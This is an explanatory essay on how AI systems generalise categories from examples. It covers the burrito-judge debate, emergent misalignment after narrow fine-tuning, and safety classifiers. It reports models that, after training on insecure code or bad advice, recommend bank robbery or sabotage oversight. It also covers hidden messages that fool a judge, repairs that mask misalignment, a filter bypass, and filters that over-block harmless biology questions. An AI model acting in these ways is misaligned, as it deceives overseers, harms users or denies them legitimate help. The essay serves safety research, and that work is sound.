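Studies of language models provide some support for Christiano's view. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that the leading models of the time almost always abstained on one set of questions with no known answer, but hardly ever on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Post-training improved abstention overall, but not on questions that left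 out necessary context. Those questions are the most similar to a category whose examples leave its boundary open.

More recent work suggests that training can change this behaviour. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the improvement its title describes, and *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that one example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. If one example can change the behaviour, it may also be easy to lose. Tests also have to count needless abstentions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tests models on 8,220 questions, of which 3,678 are unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would fail on the other 4,542.

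### A judge instead of a boundary

Asking helps only if somebody knows the answer. A KWIK learner treats every label as correct, but a user may approve a burrito that contains an unfamiliar poison. Christiano and Yudkowsky's March 2016 exchange was largely about whether a good enough judge could exist.

Christiano (2016) saw no hope of getting a system to generalize "burrito" from examples the way people intended. He preferred to reward the system based on an actual judge's verdicts, and expected it to learn "definitely a burrito" from those verdicts without a built-in preference for narrow rules.

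Yudkowsky found this puzzling because generalising cautiously from sample burritos seemed to him much simpler than defining an ideal judge. He thought defining one would probably require a theory of all the poisons that people could detect with enough computing power. He also doubted that anyone could protect such a judge from the system.

Christiano's imagined judge would check one burrito in a hundred, using fifty times the burrito-maker's resources for each check. This would raise the average resources used per burrito by only half. But if every burrito were poisoned, there would be an even chance that the first 69 all went unchecked. Occasional checks can train a system to avoid faults that the judge recognises, but they don't stop a particular bad burrito from reaching someone. Christiano also wanted the judge to assess the steps of a plan before the system takes them, because this is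 easier for the judge.

Making the judge more intelligent than the system may not be enough either. Taylor and colleagues note that a system asked to write a novel could plagiarise one, which is easier to do than to detect. In another example, a system draws pictures of cats and hides encrypted messages in the least significant bits. Without the key, even a more intelligent judge can't tell these pictures from ones without messages. They discuss Christiano's suggestion that the system should also produce a report to help the judge, such as a list of the works a novel copies from. But nobody knew what such a report should contain in general. Christiano agreed that simply asking the judge would not work. He hoped that the judge could also inspect the burrito-maker's computation and change its training to make that computation easier to understand.

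Christiano's view therefore requires a judge that can recognise bad burritos, including ones designed to deceive it, and that the system can't corrupt. "Definitely a burrito" must also be easy to learn from the judge's verdicts. Yudkowsky's approach doesn't require a judge that can recognise every poison, but the examples and the system's vocabulary must then determine a narrow rule that excludes those poisons, and the rule must withstand a powerful search.

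Christiano thought experiments could settle how much ordinary learning would handle without special help. Yudkowsky worried that the answer might come too late. A simple system might fail in ways that a more capable one would not, or succeed only because its tests resembled its training. Either way, people could keep disagreeing until they had to rely on the system.

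## How broadly do trained language models generalise from narrow examples?

Language models now make it easy to run the kind of experiment Christiano had in mind. A model can learn a category from examples in its prompt, which leave the model unchanged, or through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. With examples in the prompt, some models accept far too much into the category and others accept almost nothing new. After fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, many models behave badly on subjects that the new training data did not cover.

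### Language models in the number game

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, tested GPT-4 on Tenenbaum's number game. Players see a few numbers from a hidden category and judge whether others belong. GPT-4's answers differed clearly from people's. Ellis also built a system in which a language model trained on computer code proposed up to 100 rules in plain English for each set of numbers, and a Bayesian calculation weighed them using the size principle and a prior fitted to human judgements. This system predicted the average ratings of eight people very closely. A language model of the time could evidently suggest the rules that people consider, even though GPT-4's direct answers didn't reflect the same weighing of those rules.

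*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* tested whether five models, including GPT-4o, favour a narrower rule when the examples would be an unlikely coincidence under a broader one. One set of examples was 93, 43, 83 and 53, which are all odd and all end in 3. There are 50 odd numbers up to 100 and 10 that end in 3, so four random draws are 5⁴, or 625, times as likely to produce these examples under the narrower rule. People strongly preferred that rule, but GPT-4o did not when the prompt only asked whether another number belonged. Some models accepted most numbers. Llama-3-8B, for example, answered yes to 85 percent of the questions, compared with 24 percent for people.

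GPT-4o scored 0.98 out of 1 on a test of which numbers have which properties, so it didn't lack the relevant knowledge. When the prompt listed the properties of the examples and of the number in question, GPT-4o's answers became very similar to people's, though the weaker models improved less consistently. Similarly, a burrito-maker could have a good concept of poison but not use it in its judgements until somebody mentions poison.

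By contrast, OpenAI's o1-mini generalised too narrowly. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave it 255 sets of one to four numbers and asked whether each number from 1 to 100 belonged with them. After seeing only 15, people thought that nearby numbers and multiples of 5 might belong, but o1-mini accepted little besides 15 itself. Of the Bayesian models they tested, the one closest to o1-mini's answers had no prior and always adopted the rule with the highest likelihood, which for a single example is the rule that includes only that number.

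With four examples, o1-mini came about as close to the full Bayesian model as people did, but it still relied on arithmetical rules and gave little weight to how close the numbers were to each other. The models in *CogGym* that accepted 41 because it is odd did the same. *CogGym* chose that item because people and models disagreed about it, so the item doesn't show how common the mistake is. Across 91 text experiments on many kinds of everyday reasoning, the best of 50 models accounted for 59 percent of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 93 percent for agreement among people.

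### Simple, narrow or neither

Most number games can't separate a preference for simple rules from a preference for broad ones, because the simple rules are often the broad ones. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) separated the two by showing GPT-4 strings of ones and zeros with answers that fitted both a simple rule (copy the first digit) and a more complex one (take the majority of the second, fourth and fifth digits). Each rule gives the answer "one" for half of all possible strings, so neither is narrower. GPT-4 consistently followed the simpler rule. Small networks trained from scratch on sequences of symbols did the same. When each symbol depended only on the one before it, the networks used that pattern, although a more complicated one based on the previous three symbols would also have fitted.

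This preference weakens when a model has to choose several rules that work together. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, asked seven models to explain observations about invented creatures. In their example with real animals, a few rats and squirrels are observed to be mammals. The simplest explanation is that all rodents are mammals, but separate rules for rats and for squirrels cover the same observations. Even GPT-5.4 and o3 often covered every observation without finding the simplest explanation. They found it less often as the family tree of creatures grew taller. Some models merely repeated the observations, again giving the bare list.

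Other studies let the model choose which cases to ask about. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) showed each of 12 models three things, such as three kinds of vertebrate, and had it work out the hidden category, such as "animal", by proposing further groups of three. The examples always came from a smaller category inside the right one, so a narrow first guess was natural. For almost every model, more than half of the guesses it tested were narrower than the right category. GPT-5-Nano won the fewest games, at 12 percent, and GPT-5.2-Chat won the most, at 75 percent. Models that tried things outside their current guess tended to win more.

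In 92 percent of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as "all the names begin with the same letter". Such a rule has the same weakness as a rule about photographs of burritos, because it describes the animals' names rather than the animals.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with groups of three numbers. Most of the 11 models mainly proposed cases that fitted their current guess. For the six models that reasoned at length before answering, two prompts to consider opposites or counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent. One of these prompts made several of the other models do worse.

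Both studies treat the habit of testing cases inside one's guess as a weakness. Bertolazzi and colleagues explain that it is a weakness only if the guess is too narrow. If the guess is too broad, everything outside it is also outside the category, so only a test inside the guess can expose the error. For example, a burrito-maker trained to test cases outside its current rule would discover sooner that fish is allowed. But to find out that its rule wrongly allows poison, it would have to ask about burritos it already accepts.

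### From insecure code to robbing a bank

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that these answers included telling users to electrocute themselves, proposing violence as a way to make quick money, and arguing for the eradication of humanity.

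Betley and colleagues ran several controls. A model trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. In the most informative control, they kept the insecure code and changed only the requests, so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. A model trained on these conversations did not become broadly misaligned either. The code was the same as in the original experiment, so the difference must come from what the conversation implied about why someone would write it.

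*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field, the researchers generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers. They tested the trained models on 44 questions, one of which asked for ten ways to make money quickly. A model trained on incorrect advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

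| Training | Broad misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | Yes |
| Incorrect advice in any one field | Yes, more than with code |
| Secure code or correct advice | No |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards incorrect answers | Yes |
| Learning to cheat on real coding tasks | No, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |

The result for reinforcement learning is surprising because a reward carries so little information. A model that imitates thousands of bad answers might learn much from their wording, but OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained by reinforcement learning, wrote its own answers and received only a score for each. Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment must therefore be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

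The theory of learning from examples helps explain why the training data don't keep the behaviour narrow. "Give bad advice about cars" and "give bad advice" both fit every conversation about cars. In principle, 6,000 questions in a row about cars are overwhelming evidence that the category is limited to cars, but fine-tuning often doesn't use that evidence. Domingues and colleagues trained their models to predict only the answers and not the questions, as did Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). The broad rule predicts the answers to questions about cars exactly as well as the narrow one, so this is a case of weak sampling, where the size principle doesn't favour the narrower rule.

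### Persona, intent or ease of learning

That argument explains why a broad rule is possible, but not why models so often adopt one. Domingues and colleagues group the proposed explanations into those based on a persona inside the model, the intent implied by the data, and the training process.

Wang and colleagues favour the persona explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features that people can try to interpret. They selected 1,000 that had become more active after harmful fine-tuning and tested how changing the strength of each affected the model's behaviour. Of the ten that affected misalignment most, the strongest seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Some reasoning models that had been rewarded for incorrect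 answers also wrote about playing a "bad boy" before they answered.

These interventions are good evidence that the feature helps produce the behaviour, but they don't explain why training on car advice strengthens a general feature instead of a specific one. Zhang and colleagues also consider the persona explanation more correlational than mechanistic, though the interventions partly address that objection because they change the feature directly.

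The security class result supports the explanation from intent. If a model learns what sort of character would write the answers, hidden flaws suggest a malicious one, while flaws requested for a class suggest a helpful teacher. Wang and colleagues also found slightly more misalignment after subtly incorrect advice than after obviously incorrect advice. This difference may come from the grading, because their grader set aside absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of those. Otherwise, it might fit the explanation from intent, since a subtle error looks more like an attempt to deceive.

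Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. Training on the most downvoted answers led to broad misalignment, but so did training on the most upvoted ones, though to a lesser degree. The second result is harder to reconcile with an explanation based on intent, because nothing about a popular chemistry answer suggests malice.

Even if new training of any kind overwrites some of a model's earlier safety training, that can't fully explain broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and training on incorrect advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. They also found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Training on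 the popular chemistry answers may therefore have done some general damage that has little to do with learning from bad examples.

The third explanation is that the broad behaviour is easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and others which found that a general misaligned solution is more efficient and more stable than one confined to the training subject. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution, meaning a model that fits the training data equally well but behaves better on other subjects. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time, and found no convincing case. A narrow solution may still exist, because the search covered only one model and one dataset, and different step-size schedules may all lead to the same solution.

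Ease of learning fits the earlier sections' account of simplicity. For a model that already represents a malicious character, "act like that character" is a shorter description than "act like that character, but only when the subject is money". This would also explain why training strengthens a general persona. But ease of learning doesn't explain the security class result by itself, because the code the model had to learn was the same. A plausible combined account is that the data suggest a kind of character for which the model already has a feature, and strengthening that feature is the easiest way to fit the data. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet been able to test them against one another.

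### What the rates measure

The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Usually, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A two-point difference in alignment score can therefore decide whether an answer counts. According to Domingues and colleagues, Gupta and others found in 2026 that using a different judge model or threshold on the same answers substantially changes the misalignment rate, and that the method doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

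The number of questions also affects the rate, and some studies use fewer than ten. With eight questions, one that a model always answers badly adds 12.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter grader than Betley and colleagues did, so their scores aren't comparable with the original 20 percent.

Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, EMERGE, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, which is strong evidence that the bad answers, not the test questions alone, cause it.

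They also found that two models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in very different ways. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that training on insecure code tended to produce privacy violations and attempts to gain control, while training on incorrect advice produced harmful recommendations. So "misbehave everywhere" is too crude a description of the rule these models learn. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a question before harmful fine-tuning could predict 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how well it behaved on that question afterwards. How far the behaviour spreads seems to depend partly on what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

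### Two hundred good answers

This kind of misalignment can be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on benign examples. The misalignment was gone after about 200 examples, which didn't have to concern alignment. When the training set mixed correct and incorrect answers from the start, the outcome depended on the proportion of incorrect ones.

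In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or safety. The models also began to refuse less in other areas, such as bias. Adding a small set of examples from the affected areas largely restored the refusals there, while the models still complied in the chosen area.

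This works much like a near miss such as 23 in the number game. A refusal on a question about bias is evidence against "stop refusing everything" but is consistent with "stop refusing questions about cybersecurity". In both cases, the useful examples are those that the broad rule covers and the narrow rule doesn't.

The OpenAI result fits the theory less well. Suppose the 200 benign examples are good answers about health. A learner that kept every rule consistent with all its data would conclude that it should write insecure code and give good health advice, and it would still have to guess about everything else. The order of the examples wouldn't change its conclusion. But order can matter a great deal for a fine-tuned model, and this one saw the benign examples last, though they were only about 3 percent of the 6,200 it saw.

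Corrective training also generalises broadly, much as the harmful training did. A few hundred good answers to one kind of question can improve a model's answers to quite different kinds. This helps when the last examples are good, but it means that the model has not learned a stable boundary that will hold under further training.

Another difference is that supervised fine-tuning has no real negative examples. The model is trained to imitate every answer in the data, so a good answer can show it what to do but can't label an insecure program as a mistake. Such labels can work in a prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, found that harmful answers in a prompt affected some models' answers to unrelated questions when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue, but not when it labelled them as negative examples. Reinforcement learning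 can also penalise an answer directly, but only one the model happened to produce, not a near miss that somebody chose to mark a boundary.

The most important difference is that a fine-tuned model has no list of candidate rules to inspect. In the number game, an observer can see when the last dangerous rule has been eliminated. After fine-tuning, researchers can only ask the model more questions, or look for features such as the toxic persona and hope that these capture what changed. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and others (2026) showing that some repairs hide the misalignment without removing it, so the repaired models pass the standard tests but misbehave again when a prompt contains certain cues. If a model misbehaved only when a request resembled its original training data, asking it eight or even 44 general questions would not reveal the problem.

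## What changes when the category to be learned is "dangerous"?

A narrow rule is cautious only when it describes what a system may do. For example, a learner that stays close to positive examples of burritos that are safe to make refuses anything unfamiliar. But if the positive examples are dangerous requests that a system should block, the narrowest rule blocks only those examples and lets every new dangerous request through.

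| Category learned | Narrowest rule | If the rule is too narrow | If the rule is too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted: safe burritos | Allows only the burritos shown | The system refuses a good burrito | The system makes a poisoned burrito |
| Forbidden: dangerous requests | Blocks only the requests shown | The system answers a harmful request | The system blocks a harmless request |

A false positive is therefore a much smaller problem for a rule about danger. The rule blocks a harmless request, which is usually just a nuisance. The serious error is a false negative, where the rule misses a harmful request.

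Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 in the number game were numbers to avoid. "All odd numbers" would be a more cautious guess than "odd numbers from 3 to 19", which would be risky. The size principle would also work against safety. In the earlier illustration, adding 7 and 11 to the examples cut the probability that 51 belonged to the category from 73 percent to 7 percent. If the category were "dangerous", the learner would have become confident that 51 was harmless just because nobody had shown it a dangerous number above 19. That confidence would be misplaced, because attackers don't choose their requests at random.

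Developers could avoid this problem by learning the category of permitted requests instead, as Ganguly and colleagues did with their detector trained only on safe prompts. This suits a machine with one job, such as making burritos. But people ask a general assistant about almost anything, and a narrow rule for what they may ask blocks many harmless but unfamiliar requests, like the Swahili conversations in Feng and colleagues' tests. AI developers who want to prevent biological, chemical and cyber attacks therefore usually train separate classifiers, often smaller models, to check requests and sometimes answers for danger. They have to deliberately make the forbidden category broad enough.

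### A boundary made of alarming words

One easy way to broaden the category is to block alarming words. A filter trained on violent requests and ordinary small talk may learn to treat any message containing "kill" as dangerous. This rule is short, fits every training label and covers many threats that weren't in the training examples. It also blocks "how do I kill a Python process", a programmer's question about stopping a running program.

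Refusing harmless requests like this is called over-refusal. Like the poisoned burrito, it results from a rule that is too simple. The burrito rule doesn't require that the food be safe, and the filter's rule doesn't require that somebody could get hurt.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open filter from Astroware AI, describes XSTest as a test of this problem. XSTest's harmless prompts contain words that seem risky, which probably helps explain why Ganguly and colleagues' detector did so badly on it. Measuring how unusual a prompt is doesn't help much if the safe and unsafe prompts resemble each other.

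### From a written policy to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic builds its filters. The company starts with a written policy, called a constitution, that lists harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes common medications and high-school chemistry.

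A language model trained only to be helpful then writes requests and answers for the items on both lists. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples so that the same content appears in many forms. They add ordinary harmless conversations and train another language model as a filter to tell dangerous content from harmless content. The variations help the filter ignore irrelevant features, and filters trained with more kinds of variation generally caught more attacks.

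*HaloGuard 1.0* relies more heavily on near misses. Its policy has 46 sections divided into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless requests with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different purpose. For example, one request might be for an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords, and its partner for advice on teaching staff to recognise such emails. A rule based on topic gets one of the two wrong, so training pushes the filter to take purpose into account.

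The developers also included both harmful and harmless examples in each of the filter's 46 languages. If a language appeared only in attacks, the filter could learn that the language itself was dangerous, just as the network in the tank story learned to detect sunny weather.

Near misses help only if their labels are right. Sharma and colleagues also had an automated attacker generate examples, but left them out of the training data for their chemical-weapons filter because the supposedly harmless ones were so similar to the forbidden categories that they made the data noisier.

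### How often filters are wrong

Sharma and colleagues first asked people to attack a prototype that refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version for the same kinds of weapons stopped more attacks and wrongly refused only about 1.74 percent. A better filter can therefore reduce both missed attacks and wrong refusals, whereas making the same filter stricter reduces missed attacks but increases wrong refusals.

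*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further progress at Anthropic. The table compares its final system with Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons filter and the smaller of the two HaloGuard models.

| Filter | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than without the filter | Under 5% of test attacks |
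| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% of ordinary traffic | One serious failure in about 198,000 attempts |
| HaloGuard 1.0, smaller model | 4.3% of harmless test prompts | 9.5% of harmful test prompts |

These figures are not directly comparable. Most ordinary traffic has nothing to do with weapons, while HaloGuard's seven test collections include many sensitive prompts. The 198,000 attempts came from people probing the system for an estimated 1,736 hours, and a failure counted as serious only if one attack obtained substantial answers to more than five of eight questions. HaloGuard's developers reviewed its apparent misses and concluded that most were harmless prompts with the wrong label. If they are right, its true miss rate is well below 9.5 percent, but that depends on their judgement of what is harmful.

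A single filter's false-positive rate also depends on who is using it. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons filter added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, but it blocked an additional 3.4 percent of 1,000 conversations about chemistry. It wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in one set of exam questions and 26 percent in a more advanced set. A chemist could therefore find a filter almost unusable even if the average user never notices it. Larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, so some of the mistakes came from a lack of chemical knowledge.

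### Fifty harmless requests for each harmful one

Even a low error rate produces many wrong blocks when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the rest:

9,999 × 0.005 ≈ 50

Even if the filter never misses a harmful request, it blocks about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. About 98 percent of blocked requests are therefore harmless, so a block is weak evidence that a user means harm.

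If the filter wrongly blocked only 0.05 percent of harmless requests, the ratio would fall to five to one. If only one request in a million were harmful, the ratio would be a hundred times higher at either error rate.

A developer may accept thousands of wrong blocks to stop one request that could help someone build a biological weapon. But as a filter gets stricter, each additional catch can require many more wrong blocks. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and a stricter setting catches 99 of them instead of 90 but raises the number of wrong blocks from 5,000 to 50,000. That is 5,000 more wrong blocks for each of the nine additional catches, although the average for all 99 is only about 500.

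One way to refuse fewer harmless requests is to follow a suspicious result with a more accurate check instead of a refusal. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a check that uses very little compute monitors every conversation and sends about 550 of every 10,000 requests to a more accurate filter. Only about five of the 10,000 end in a refusal.

### What Fable 5 blocked

Wrong blocks also do less harm if a weaker model answers the blocked request instead. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted partners could use, but with additional filters. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, these filters respond to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of advanced AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's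 outputs.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically rerouted certain requests on these subjects to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A harmless user who triggered a filter could still get an answer, while a malicious one would get only the help Opus 4.8 could give.

Anthropic deliberately set the boundary wide enough to include some requests that are probably harmless, so that its filter would miss fewer harmful ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these extra blocked requests as a "safety margin", which was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In biology, the filter blocked almost everything, so the rule for what it permitted was very narrow.

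Most users saw little of this. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that at least 95 percent of sessions ran without switching to the weaker model. But people who asked about biology were affected much more. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test, the filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

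| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to show that the filter was stricter with school biology than with virology, since a gap this large in that direction would arise by chance about one time in 20. But the filter blocked all 15 school biology questions, which would happen only about 4 percent of the time if its true rate were 80 percent, so it must block most questions of this kind.

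The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* that journalists at The Verge had similar results. Fable 5 would not answer questions about cell membranes, mitochondria or the causes of hay fever, but it briefly described the explosive TNT, without instructions for making it. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

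In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff rewrote the policy to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the filter on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, switches to a weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85 percent. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

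The 85 percent figure measures only one kind of error. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally responds to harmful and dual-use requests, meaning those with both beneficial and harmful uses, but does not report a miss rate.

Users can also trigger a filter without typing anything sensitive. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. If a user asks a harmless question about a long report, a passage they have never read could therefore cause a switch to another model.

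### Testing both sides of the boundary

A useful test of a filter needs both harmful and harmless requests, preferably on the same subjects, because a filter could get a perfect score on only one kind by blocking everything or blocking nothing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, reports results for harmful and harmless requests in the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. The two sets may not match in wording.

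The table shows how often each model responded safely to a harmful request and how often it refused a harmless one. Each cell gives the result for the model alone, then with the standing instructions Anthropic adds in its chat service.

| Model | Safe response to a harmful request | Refusal of a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67%, then 99.53% | 0%, then 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34%, then 98.54% | 0.09%, then 0.47% |
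| Sonnet 5 | 96.67%, then 99.20% | 0.59%, then 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94%, then 99.54% | 0.01%, then 0.59% |

The instructions made every model safer on harmful requests and more likely to refuse harmless ones. When both models had the instructions, Fable 5.1 was safer than Sonnet 5 on harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones, so its boundary was better placed, not just stricter.

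Most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without the instructions came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give a dose for an injection but explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic's strict grading flagged many such answers even when they discouraged drug use. Some people would call this advice harm reduction, so the score depends partly on what the graders count as harmful.

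These tests ran without the external filters. Fable 5 alone refused only 0.01 percent of the harmless requests, but its filter blocked more than a third of the exam questions in the unsigned test. Users deal with the model and its filter together, so a low over-refusal score for the model alone can be misleading.

The overall number of refusals can be misleading too. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often models refused to screen 200 biological sequences for danger, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 had similar totals, 94 and 89, but Opus 4.8 distinguished the two kinds of sequence much better. It refused 71 toxin stand-ins and 18 harmless sequences, while Sonnet 5 refused 57 and 37. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Since the task was a safety check, even the refusals on toxin stand-ins were unhelpful.

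### New examples or a better definition

When someone finds a gap in a filter, its developers can add examples of what it missed. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a technique that got past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic trained an improved filter that blocked this technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to *Redeploying Fable 5*. But the forbidden category had grown beyond the reported technique, and the new filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't report how much related misuse the change also caught.

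Sharma and colleagues provide better evidence about new attacks. They tested their chemical-weapons filter on 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from its training data. The model refused over 95 percent of them with the filter and 14 percent without it. But every attack was aimed at one of the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test did not cover new kinds of misuse. They had not trained the filter to recognise other harms, such as plans for a bank robbery.

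They also prompted a language model with a written definition of what to block and a few examples, half harmful and half harmless, all of which the model had misjudged without examples in the prompt. Adding more examples to the definition generally helped the model catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate. The best results came from using the definition to generate a large set of synthetic training data. A smaller model trained on the full set did better than the prompted model did with 32 examples.

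Adding examples generated from the list of harmless topics improved the filter's detection of attacks by over 40 percent, compared with using only the general pool of harmless conversations. The filter could then be stricter with attacks without blocking too many ordinary requests. This shows that writing down what is allowed is a good way to find the near misses that a general collection lacks. It isn't evidence that definitions are better than examples, because the list worked by supplying examples.

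People can also read a written policy, argue about it and revise it, as Anthropic did for biology. Its cybersecurity policy has four levels, which Anthropic describes with examples:

- **Prohibited:** ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems.
- **High-risk dual use:** penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system to find its weaknesses.
- **Low-risk dual use:** scanning publicly accessible systems.
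- **Benign:** debugging, log analysis and security training.

Fable 5's filter was meant to block everything in the top two levels, and it also blocked a large fraction of low-risk requests as part of the safety margin.

Even a clear definition can depend on facts that the filter doesn't have. A legitimate penetration test may look exactly like an attack, because the difference is who is doing it and whether they have permission. The policy also forbids finding software flaws that other widely available models could not easily find. That boundary moves whenever another company releases a better model, so an example's correct label may become wrong within months.

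Developers can replace such a condition with one that is easier to check. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. A filter can apply this rule much more easily than judge intentions, but the rule also blocks defenders who have only the compiled program.

Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic points out that scientists making live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker send the same request, no rule about its text can tell them apart. Anthropic has therefore started to verify life-science professionals and give them access with less restrictive filters. The category to define is then "people who may ask", and a narrow rule for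 that category is cautious again because it excludes doubtful cases.
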